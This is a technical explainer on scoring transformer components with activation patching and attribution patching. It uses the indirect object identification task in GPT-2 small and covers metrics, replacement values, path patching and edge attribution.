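# Backward attribution and forward patching for scoring transformer components

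## What does it mean to score a component of a transformer?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current large language models, consists of many similar parts stacked in layers. Its weights don't directly show which parts produce which behaviour. Scoring a component means giving one of these parts a number that estimates how much it contributes to one chosen behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Scoring is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, call this kind of localization a basic goal of the field.

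Researchers get these scores in two main ways. Forward patching, whose standard form is activation patching, replaces the value of one component at a time and reruns the model each time to see what changes. Backward attribution, whose standard form is attribution patching, estimates the results of all those replacements from one gradient computation. Both methods keep the weights, the numbers that training produced, fixed. Forward patching changes only the activations, the intermediate values that the model computes on a particular input, and backward attribution differentiates with respect to them.

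### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns decoder-only transformers, which predict the next token of a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model first turns each token into a vector called its embedding. The rest of the computation is easiest to follow in terms of the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes. The stream is a running vector at each token position. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back in, so at any depth the vector is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

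A layer has an attention part followed by an MLP part. In modern models, a step called LayerNorm comes before each part and standardizes the vector by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, and each head multiplies the stream by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector at each position. The dot product of one position's query with an earlier position's key measures how strongly the later position should draw on the earlier one. The softmax function exponentiates these dot products and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, to give positive weights that add up to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the value vectors, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. Since the heads' outputs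 are added together, it makes sense to score each head separately.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function such as GELU, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the neuron activations. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

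In a notation close to that of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, layer $l$ updates the stream $x$ like this:

$$x^{\text{mid},l} = x^{l-1} + \sum_h \text{Attn}^{l,h}(x^{l-1}), \qquad x^{l} = x^{\text{mid},l} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x^{\text{mid},l})$$

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix, which gives one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax over the logits gives the probabilities for the next token.

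As Ferrando and colleagues point out, the logits are therefore a sum with one term per component. Using each term as its component's score has two problems. GPT-2 and most later models apply a final LayerNorm before the unembedding, so the sum is exact only if one treats that rescaling as a constant. The more serious problem is that each term covers only the component's direct contribution. A head in layer 2 also changes the input of every later layer, and much of its influence may come through those layers. Activation patching measures the total effect, direct and indirect, and attribution patching is meant to estimate the same thing.

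### The prompt pair and the metric

Scoring a component requires a measurable behaviour. The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) using GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. Each prompt names two people, repeats one of them as the giver of something, and stops where the recipient should come. For example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" should continue with "Mary". The task is still in use, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives some practical reasons: the answer is a single token, and the template varies in controlled ways.

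Almost every component does something on any given sentence, so researchers use a prompt pair, two inputs that differ in one controlled respect. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda uses the sentence above as the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt is the same sentence with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave", which makes "John" the right answer.

The metric is a single number computed from the model's output. For IOI it is usually the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which should be positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. Softmax divides the exponentials of both logits by the same sum, so the logit difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two names' probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name over 100,000 IOI sentences, and a difference of that size means odds of about 35 to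 1. Other possible metrics are the probability of the right token and the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, partly because probability can miss components that push against the right answer.

Everything about a score is relative to the pair. Both of Nanda's prompts call for a name at the end, so a component that only helps the model to predict some name or other will have much the same activation on both. It gets a score near zero, however essential it is to the sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, go through several corruptions of an IOI sentence and what each one traces:

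- Changing only the giver, as Nanda's pair does, alters both which name is the recipient and where that name stands in the first clause. The scores pick up components that track either fact.
- Exchanging the two names everywhere ("Mary and John … Mary") keeps the recipient in second place, so components that track only its position drop out.
- Making the giver a third person ("John and Mary … Alice") removes the repetition that the task depends on, and the scores pick up components that respond to a repeated name.

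A single pair also adds noise from its particular words. Nanda found that a fixed bias in GPT-2 small favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit, when the whole logit difference was about 3. Averaging over the pair and its mirror image, which swaps the clean and corrupted prompts, cancels this bias.

The patch direction δ is the activation that the researcher puts in minus the activation it replaces. In a decoder-only model, a position's activations depend only on the tokens up to that position. The example sentence has fourteen tokens and the prompts first differ at the tenth, so δ and every score are exactly zero at the first nine positions.

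### The gradient with respect to an activation

A forward pass runs the model from tokens through the layers to the logits. A backward pass starts from one number computed from the output and applies the chain rule back through the layers to compute the derivative of that number with respect to each intermediate value.

Training adjusts the weights, so the engineer computes the derivatives of the loss with respect to them. Here the weights are frozen, and the researcher keeps the derivatives of the metric with respect to the activations. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, note that these derivatives already appear as intermediate terms in one ordinary backward pass.

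In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) write the metric as a function $M(a)$ of a single activation, with the rest of the input context held fixed. If $a$ is a vector of $d$ numbers, so is the gradient $\nabla_a M$, and each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the metric changes with the matching entry of $a$. If one entry of the gradient is 0.2, raising the matching entry of $a$ by 0.01 raises the logit difference by about 0.002, once the later layers have recomputed their outputs. This holds for small changes. Most of the difficulties with attribution patching arise because it applies the same rate to the whole of δ, which is often not small.

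### Nodes, edges and circuits

How many scores there are depends on what counts as a component. One can score a whole attention or MLP layer, a single head or a single neuron. For any of these, one can treat all token positions together or give each position its own score. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each and a stream of 768 dimensions. GPT-2 XL, its largest sibling, has 48 layers and 1,600 dimensions, which makes 25 heads per layer at the usual 64 dimensions per head. The counts follow:

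| Component | GPT-2 small, positions together | GPT-2 small, 14 positions apart | GPT-2 XL, positions together | GPT-2 XL, 100 positions apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention or MLP layer | 24 | 336 | 96 | 9,600 |
| Attention head | 144 | 2,016 | 1,200 | 120,000 |
| MLP neuron | 36,864 | 516,096 | 307,200 | 30,720,000 |

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, divide heads more finely, scoring each head's query, key, value and output separately, which multiplies the head counts by four. They also report that Chinchilla, a much larger model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron-and-position pairs on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Heimersheim and Nanda's rule of thumb is to start with coarse components and move to finer ones.

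So far, each score belongs to a node, which is a component in a graph of the model's computation. An edge connects one component's output to another's input. Replacing a node's output changes what every later component receives from it, while replacing the value on one edge changes what only one later component receives from it.

A transformer has far more edges than nodes, because the residual stream connects every component to every later one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small. This total counts the embedding as a node and treats each head's query, key and value inputs separately. Of these edges, 31,320 lead into heads, 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the final output.

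A circuit is the subgraph responsible for a behaviour. Hanna and colleagues add that it should be the smallest subgraph that still reproduces the whole model's behaviour on the task. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for IOI has 26 of the 144 heads, and its main heads fall into three groups. Duplicate token heads signal that "John" has already occurred. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) then reduce later heads' attention to "John", and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. When researchers select nodes and ignore edges, the result need not be connected. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) uses "circuit" in this looser sense, for any set of components selected by their scores.

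### Two things called faithfulness

The literature uses "faithful" both for scores and for circuits, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

Syed and colleagues test how faithful attribution patching's approximations are by comparing each backward score with the patch effect, which is the change in the metric when activation patching replaces the same component or edge. "Agreement" is a better word for this than "faithfulness". The comparison concerns one component or edge at a time and treats the activation patching result as correct by definition.

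Hanna and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the model still behaves the same way on the task after they replace everything outside the circuit with values from the corrupted prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) similarly compares the model's output with parts removed to the full model's output, and treats faithfulness as a matter of degree. Circuit faithfulness is a property of a whole set of components, and individual scores affect it only by determining which components are in the set.

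A method can do well at matching patch effects and badly at finding a circuit, or the reverse. If a backward score is always exactly twice the patch effect, its numerical agreement is poor, but it ranks the components in the right order, so the fifty highest-scoring components are the same and make the same circuit. When either of two heads can do a job alone, corrupting one changes almost nothing because the other still works. Both heads therefore have patch effects near zero. A score that agrees perfectly with patching will rank both low, and a circuit that omits both will fail. Zhang and Wang similarly treat component-level accuracy and edge-level faithfulness as distinct objectives.

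Which of the two matters depends on what the scores are for. The most common use is finding circuits, for which circuit faithfulness is the natural test. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a software library, also passes the scores to tools that change the model, such as pruning, which removes components that contribute little. Someone who prunes a model mostly wants the remainder to keep working, so circuit faithfulness is the more relevant test, though it is only a proxy if the pruning deletes components instead of giving them corrupted values.

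*Failure by Interference* (2025) uses activation patching to find the attention heads involved when language models get balanced parentheses wrong. Debugging of this kind requires an accurate score for the particular head suspected of causing an error. Testing the whole circuit doesn't ensure this, because a circuit can pass even when the score of a single head is badly off.

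## How does forward patching measure a component's effect?

The patch effect, against which researchers check backward scores, comes from a direct experiment on the running model.

Take the IOI pair from above and head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, one of its name mover heads. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.) The experiment goes like this:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, where Mary gives the bag, and save the output of head 9.9.
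2. Run the model on the clean prompt, where John gives the bag, and record the logit difference.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the output of head 9.9 with the saved one.
4. Let the rest of the model compute as usual, and record the new logit difference.

In step 3, layers 0 to 8 and the other eleven heads of layer 9 produce the same outputs as before because their inputs haven't changed. The MLP of layer 9 and everything in layers 10 and 11 recompute their outputs from the changed residual stream. Researchers usually overwrite the activation with a hook, a function that the software calls at a chosen point in the forward pass and that can read or change the activation there.

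In the notation of Kramár and colleagues, slightly simplified, the effect of component $n$ is

$$I(n) = M\big(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\big) - M(x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt the model runs on, $x'$ is the prompt that supplies the replacement activation, $n(x')$ is the component's activation on $x'$, and $M$ is the metric. If the clean logit difference is 3.0 and the patch lowers it to 1.8, the effect is −1.2. Zhang and Nanda divide the effect by the gap in the metric between the clean and corrupted runs. If the logit difference on the corrupted prompt is −3.0, the gap is 6.0, and the patch moves the logit difference a fifth of the way to its corrupted value.

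Kramár and colleagues average $I(n)$ over many prompt pairs and then take the absolute value as the component's contribution. Because they average first, a head that helps on half of the pairs and does equal harm on the other half gets a contribution of zero.

Forward patching recomputes the later layers, so $I(n)$ is exact for a given patch direction, replacement value, metric and hook location. Changing any of these can change which components look important.

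### Where the method comes from

Activation patching grew out of causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for finding how a cause produces its effect. In a standard example, a drug gives some patients headaches, they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their illness. The part of the drug's effect on the illness that passes through the aspirin is the drug's indirect effect.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treat neurons and attention heads as mediators, the role aspirin had in the earlier example. They studied gender bias with prompts such as "The nurse said that". In one example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, they keep "nurse" in the prompt, set the neuron to the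 value it takes on "man", and measure the change in the ratio. This is $I(n)$, except that they divide the change by the original ratio. An advantage over studying patients is that the same sentence can be run through the model both with and without the treatment. In GPT-2 small, changing ten heads was enough to match the effect of changing all 144.

Vig and colleagues use "indirect" for any effect that passes through the component, whatever route it then takes to the output. Other interpretability papers use it only for the part of that effect that then passes through later components.

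In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used forward patching, which they called causal tracing, to look for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They ran prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", ran them again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, and restored one clean activation at a time in the noisy run. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

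For the MLPs, Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda later compared this with restoring the same layers one at a time and adding up the effects. The joint effect at its peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. Patch effects are therefore not additive, and a strong result for a window is little evidence about any single layer in it.

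Wang and colleagues used patching to identify a whole circuit. They worked backward from the logits to the heads that affect them, and then to the heads that affect those heads.

### Noising and denoising

The four steps above describe noising, which puts a corrupted activation into the clean run. Meng and colleagues did the reverse, called denoising, by putting clean activations into a corrupted run and looking for recovery. The two methods can give very different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two imaginary circuits. Suppose that components A and B both feed into the output, and that both are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. In an AND circuit the output needs both components, while in an OR circuit either one is enough.

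| Circuit | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone | Direction that detects A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | Breaks the behaviour | No effect, because B is still off | Noising |
| A OR B | No effect, because B is still on | Restores the behaviour | Denoising |

Noising therefore tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Neither implies the other, so zero effect in one direction is weak evidence that the component doesn't matter. In real models, a head that relies on an earlier head's output behaves like an AND, and the backup heads that take over when Wang and colleagues disable the name movers behave like an OR, which is a case of self-repair.

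Denoising also favours late components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt replaces both words with random ones, restoring the head alone does not restore the behaviour, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron alone restores all of it, because the neuron's saved activation comes from a clean run and already reflects the information the head copied. A researcher who only denoises would conclude that the neuron is the entire circuit.

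The distinction between noising and denoising matters less for the pair that Nanda used, because both prompts are ordinary IOI sentences and either could be labelled "clean". Noising a pair is the same run as denoising it with the labels swapped, except that the sign of the metric is reversed. Averaging over pairs with both labellings therefore gives the same scores for noising and denoising, up to sign. The averages can differ when the corrupted prompt lacks the behaviour altogether, for example when a third person gives the bag and no name repeats.

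### What to put in the component's place

The simplest alternative to taking replacement values from a corrupted prompt is to set the component's output to zero, which amounts to deleting it. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results. They suggest that later parts of the model may rely on a component's average output as a constant, so removing it disrupts the model in ways unrelated to the task. They used the component's mean activation instead, which removes only what varies between prompts.

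The mean depends on which prompts are averaged. Every IOI sentence contains a repeated name, so a mean over IOI sentences would still carry the information that a name repeats. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three different names. They computed a separate mean for each sentence template to preserve the grammatical information.

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe two ways a replacement value can hurt the model's performance. It deletes information about the input that the component was carrying, and the researcher wants to measure the effect of this deletion. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Later layers then respond as if to a different input, or to a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

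To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the component with the constant that does the least harm. Write $f(x)$ for the model's output on $x$ and $L$ for a loss that compares two outputs. Then

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, L\big(f(x \mid n \leftarrow a),\, f(x)\big)$$

The best constant replacement, $a^*$, is the one with the lowest expected loss. Gradient descent, usually starting from the mean, is used to find it. No other replacement that ignores the current input can do better on average. Zero and the mean are themselves constants, so neither can have a lower expected loss than $a^*$. The expected loss of a randomly drawn activation is a weighted average of the losses of different constants, so it can't be lower than the loss of the best one. Since $a^*$ also carries no information about the input, any extra loss from the other methods must come from spoofing.

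On IOI in GPT-2 small, the extra loss is large. Li and Janson scored the attention heads and MLP layers with each kind of replacement and compared the rankings with those from a corrupted prompt. Their corrupted prompt was the same sentence with random, distinct names.

| Replacement | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under this one (median component) | Rank correlation with corrupted-prompt scores |
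|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Activation from a random IOI prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Activation from the corrupted prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, nearly nine tenths of the loss under zero ablation comes from zero being a misleading value rather than from missing information. Using activations from a matched corrupted prompt instead reduces this problem considerably, because the two prompts share most of their tokens and the replacement is consistent with the rest of the run.

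This is a good reason to prefer prompt pairs where they exist. For behaviours with no natural pair, the optimal constant looks like the best substitute, though it requires an optimization for each component. It also measures something slightly different, which is how well the model could do without the component's information rather than which components carry the difference between two particular prompts. Any comparison between patch effects and backward scores has to use the same replacement for both. The patch direction δ depends on the replacement, so a patch effect from zero ablation and a backward score from a prompt pair measure different things.

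Causal tracing creates the corrupted run by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, so nobody has to write a corrupted prompt. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. The activation patched into this run still comes from the clean run.

Zhang and Nanda tested whether corrupting prompts with noise gives the same results as exchanging the key tokens for similar ones. On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the peak that Meng and colleagues had found in the middle MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise than with token exchange. It hardly stood out with token exchange. On IOI, the two methods identified different sets of heads. With noise, two of the metrics even gave head 0.10 a negative effect, though Wang and colleagues had found that it helps with the task.

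The name movers' attention suggests why. On clean prompts, they put 0.58 of their attention on the recipient's name. After a token exchange, they are just as selective, with the two names' roles switched, but after noise they split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers, then recovers the full logit difference in the token-exchange run (1.04 on the normalized scale) but only about half of it in the noisy run (0.49). The noise seems to break the mechanism as well as remove the information. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, however, token exchange gave sharper peaks than noise. They recommend token exchange wherever the prompts allow it.

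### What to measure at the output

The choice of metric can determine whether patching detects a component. GPT-2 small has two negative name mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which reduce the model's preference for the correct name. In Zhang and Nanda's denoising experiments, a head counted as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. Both negative heads met this threshold when the metric was the logit difference, but 11.10 missed it when the metric was probability. The original answer has a probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch can lower it by more than 0.03. The threshold for detection was −0.027, and head 11.10 scored −0.022. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability in the corrupted run fell to 0.0005, and that metric could detect neither head, though the logit difference still detected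 both.

Probability also distorts the size of positive effects. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Since the logits are roughly a sum of the components' contributions, a metric that is linear in the logits reflects those contributions more closely. The choice of metric can affect a study's conclusions. In factual recall experiments with token exchange, Zhang and Nanda found that the summed effects at the last subject token were 4.33 times those at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. The claim that recall happens at the last subject token looks much weaker under logit difference.

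Log probability avoids some of this, but it changes little once the right answer is already the model's top guess. It also can't distinguish a head that favours "Mary" from one that favours names in general. The logit difference handles both problems, but damage to the model can look like recovery. Suppose the difference is −3 on the corrupted prompt and +3 on the clean one. A denoising patch that only damages the model, leaving both names equally likely, moves the difference to 0, which looks like half of a full recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree, but they advise checking the individual logits as well.

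Even with a good metric, patching can miss important components if the prompt pair is poorly chosen. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name movers, the heads that write the answer, when they corrupted only the second mention of the giver. When they instead corrupted the two names in the first clause, nearly every combination of corruption and metric detected all three.

### Patching a path instead of a component

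A head with a large patch effect may write the answer into the residual stream itself, or it may only influence another head that does. Path patching separates these cases by letting the new activation reach only a chosen receiver.

Wang and colleagues first save all activations on the original sentence and on a version with three random names. They then run the original sentence again, replacing the sender head's activation with the one from the random-name version and freezing every other head at its original output, and record the receiver's input. In a final run, they give the receiver that input and let everything after it recompute.

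When the final logits were the receiver, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference, which identified them as name movers, while patching the two negative heads raised it. When the name movers' queries were the receiver, the important senders were the S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10).

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2023) extended the technique to any set of paths. A model with two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$ and a residual stream outputs $f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$. The input $x$ occurs four times, once for each path from input to output. Patching a path means feeding a different prompt into its occurrence of $x$ alone. A researcher can patch all the paths that a hypothesis treats as unimportant and see how much the output changes.

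They tried this on induction, the ability to continue a passage that has occurred before, in a small model with two attention layers. The standard account of how two heads together produce induction explained only 28.2% of the behaviour by their measure, and a version with additional paths explained 48.6%. Patching whole heads would have shown that the heads matter, but not how much of their input the account leaves out.

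### An exact intervention in the wrong place

This measurement assumes that the code changes the intended component. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program for zeroing attention heads in GPT-2 small and found that it did not change the intended heads.

On paper, each head multiplies its result by its own output matrix. The standard code instead joins the results of the layer's twelve heads, 64 numbers each, into one vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it by a single matrix, the output projection. The product also has 768 entries, so it is easy to mistake 64 of them for one head's output, but each entry mixes contributions from all twelve heads. The program's hook zeroed 64 of these mixed entries after the projection. To remove one head, the hook has to zero that head's 64 numbers before the projection.

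Huang compared both versions on a copying task. Each prompt lists four common words, then repeats the first three, and the model should supply the fourth. Each head's score was the drop in the correct word's log probability after ablating that head. Across the 144 heads, the scores from the two hooks had a correlation of 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001, and the top five again did not overlap.

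The faulty version runs without error and returns plausible numbers, each the exact effect of a real patch, but at the wrong place. Comparing them with attribution patching might not reveal the fault either, because a gradient taken at the same wrong place estimates the effect of the same wrong patch, and the two could agree well. Huang's remedy is a set of automatic tests that check, among other things, that the hook zeroes the requested head's numbers and leaves all the others unchanged.

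Huang also used a task that the model cannot do. GPT-2 small got none of 200 simple additions right, so removing a head could not lower its accuracy. An accuracy score would therefore make every head look irrelevant to arithmetic. On the copying task, accuracy was 99.5%, but removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing any answers. Huang used log probability for the scores because it still changes in both situations.

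To test whether ablating the top heads had a larger effect than ablating heads in general, Huang chose the five highest-scoring heads on half of the 200 copying prompts and measured them on the other half. Ablating one of them lowered the log probability by 0.412 nats on average (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm). For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029 nats, and 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen five, which averaged 0.051. No set of either kind reached 0.412. The layer-matched sets are the better control because four of the five chosen heads are in the first two layers, where a disturbance can spread through the whole model.

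It is much less clear that these heads are involved in copying specifically. Ablating them hurt copying 0.139 nats more than arithmetic, with a p-value of 0.078 when compared with random sets of heads. In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, which Huang had committed to report whatever the outcome, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. DistilGPT2 did show a clear difference, with a p-value of 0.001. But arithmetic is an odd comparison, since the model can't do it even without ablation.

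Huang always used zero as the replacement, never the mean or a resampled activation. Li and Janson studied the same model on a different task and traced much of the zero-ablation loss to spoofing, so the 0.412 nats probably overstates how much information these heads contribute.

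## How can one backward pass score every component?

Activation patching needs a new run of the model for every component. Nanda proposed attribution patching as a fast substitute. It runs the model once on each prompt, does one backward pass, and estimates all the patch effects from the saved results. The estimates assume that the metric changes in proportion to the size of the patch.

### From the patch effect to a formula

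Let $a$ be a component's activation in the run that the researcher patches, and $a+\delta$ the replacement. The patch effect is $M(a+\delta) - M(a)$. Taylor's theorem approximates a smooth function near a point from its derivatives at that point:

$$M(a+\delta) = M(a) + \nabla_a M(a)\cdot\delta + \text{terms of second and higher order in } \delta$$

Subtracting $M(a)$ and dropping the higher-order terms leaves the attribution patching score:

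$$\text{score} = \delta\cdot\nabla_a M(a) = \sum_i \delta_i\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}$$

Halving δ halves the score but quarters the second-order term, so the estimate is most accurate for small patches. Nanda defends the method by arguing that swapping one activation between two closely matched prompts should be a small change.

Suppose a head outputs (0, 1) on the corrupted prompt and (2, 0) on the clean one. Denoising puts the clean output into the corrupted run, so δ = (2, 0) − (0, 1) = (2, −1). If the gradient of the logit difference in the corrupted run is (0.5, 0.2), the score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, which estimates how much the patch would raise the logit difference. The second entry reduces the score because the patch lowers that entry, while a higher value would raise the logit difference. The measured effect could be 0.7 or 0.1, depending on how the gradient changes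 between (0, 1) and (2, 0).

The gradient must come from the run that receives the patch, because the expansion starts there. Nanda describes denoising and takes the gradient in the corrupted run, while Kramár and colleagues describe noising and take it in the clean run. The two directions can give different scores. In the example, if the clean-run gradient is (0.3, 0.2), the noising score is −2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.2 = −0.4, half the size of the denoising score. Mistakenly combining the denoising δ with the clean gradient would give 0.4, which is the noising score with its sign reversed.

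The prompts can also be arithmetic problems. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) take the replacement activations from prompts such as "44 + 22 =" and the gradient from the run on "44 - 22 =". They rescale the metric to be 0 on the subtraction prompt and 1 on the addition prompt, so a neuron's score estimates the fraction of that difference that replacing its activation alone would restore.

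### Why one backward pass is enough

Scoring every component requires the derivative of one number, the metric, with respect to many activations. Backpropagation computes all of these derivatives in one backward pass. For the logit difference, it starts with a gradient of +1 at the logit of "Mary", −1 at the logit of "John" and 0 at all the others. It then goes back through the unembedding and the final LayerNorm to get the gradient at the end of the residual stream.

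The stream before an MLP affects the metric in two ways: it continues unchanged to the next layer, and it is the input to the MLP. Its gradient therefore has two terms. Writing $J$ for the matrix of derivatives of the MLP's output with respect to its input (including the LayerNorm step),

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial x^{\text{mid},l}} = \frac{\partial M}{\partial x^{l}} + J^{\top}\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial x^{l}}$$

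Attention layers follow the same rule, except that $J$ also connects different positions. Each step reuses the gradient from the layer above, so a single backward pass reaches the first layer.

A head adds its output to the stream, so the gradient with respect to that output is the gradient of the stream at the point where the head writes. All twelve heads in a layer of GPT-2 small therefore have the same gradient vector at a given position, and their scores differ only because their δs differ. A neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector $w$, one column of the second MLP matrix, to the stream, so the gradient with respect to the activation is the dot product of $w$ with the gradient of the stream.

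These derivatives account for how every later layer responds to the change, as activation patching does, so the score estimates the total effect, direct and indirect. Once the activations from both runs and the gradients from one are in memory, scoring each component takes only a subtraction, an elementwise multiplication and a sum.

The method can still fail with some metrics. Some circuit-finding work measures the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched outputs. Syed and colleagues point out that this divergence is zero before any patch, its lowest possible value. A smooth function has zero gradient at its minimum, so every component would score zero. Syed and colleagues instead use metrics such as the logit difference.

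Kramár and colleagues average the measured effects over prompt pairs before taking the absolute value, but for the backward estimate they take the absolute value on each pair first, which makes positive and negative estimates less likely to cancel. A head whose effects cancel across pairs therefore has a true contribution of zero but a large backward score, even if the estimate is perfect on every pair. Comparing the two scores without accounting for this difference will show errors that come from the averaging.

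### Which scores add up

An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, and the heads share a gradient, so the layer's score is exactly the sum of its heads' scores. Likewise, an MLP layer's score is the sum of its neurons' scores, and a head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. Nanda computes all the products once, at the finest level, then adds up the ones that belong to each component. This works only with signed scores. Two neurons that score 0.5 and −0.5 together add nothing to the layer's score, but their absolute values add up to 1.

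These sums hold because the estimate is linear, whether or not the patch effects add up. When two heads in a layer form an OR circuit, noising both has a much larger effect than the sum of the effects of noising each alone, but the pair's backward score is still the sum of the two heads' scores.

Scores from different layers don't add up to the components' joint effect, even when the linear estimate is exact. Suppose two components, A and B, each output one number. A is in an early layer and outputs 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. B is in a later layer and outputs twice A's value, so its outputs are 0 and 2. The metric is A + B, which rises from 0 to 3.

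A's gradient is 3, because raising A by 1 adds 1 directly and 2 through B. Its δ is 1, so its score is 3. B's gradient is 1 and its δ is 2, so its score is 2. Each score equals the component's patch effect exactly, but the scores sum to 5, while patching both components raises the metric by only 3. A's influence through B counts twice, once in A's gradient and once in B's δ. Measured patch effects have the same double count, so neither method's scores divide a total among the layers.

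### From components to edges

A score for each edge separates these routes. Edge attribution patching, which Syed and colleagues turned into a method for finding circuits, multiplies the change in the upstream component's output by the gradient at the downstream component's input:

$$\text{score}(u\to v) = \delta_u\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial\,\text{input}_v}$$

In the example, the edge from A to B scores 1 × 2 = 2, the edge from A to the output scores 1 × 1 = 1, and the edge from B to the output scores 2 × 1 = 2. The scores of A's two outgoing edges add up to its component score of 3. Outgoing edge scores add up this way in general, because the gradient at a component's output is the sum of the gradients at all the inputs it feeds.

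One backward pass is still enough to score the edges. Syed and colleagues show that the input to $v$ is a sum of upstream outputs, so a small change to any one output has the same effect on $v$ as making that change to the whole input. All the edges into $v$ therefore share one gradient. Nanda puts the upstream differences in one matrix and the downstream gradients in another, then multiplies the two to score every pair of components.

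The gradient at $v$'s input must include only the influence that passes through $v$, whereas the ordinary gradient with respect to the stream includes influence through every later component that reads from it. The gradient needed is the one with respect to a separate copy of the stream that only $v$ reads. Nanda also treats the number that LayerNorm divides by as a constant, so that the input remains a simple sum of contributions.

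The scores of the edges into $v$ add up to the score of its whole input. For a head's query, key or value, this sum is also the component's own score, because each is a linear function of the input once the LayerNorm divisor is fixed. For an MLP the two can differ, because its output is a nonlinear function of its input.

On the IOI task, Nanda's edge scores showed details that a component score can't. Most of the influence on S-inhibition head 8.6 came through its value input, from a duplicate token head and two induction heads. The head then affected several name movers through their queries. Nanda recovered only some of the known connections and called the picture messy.

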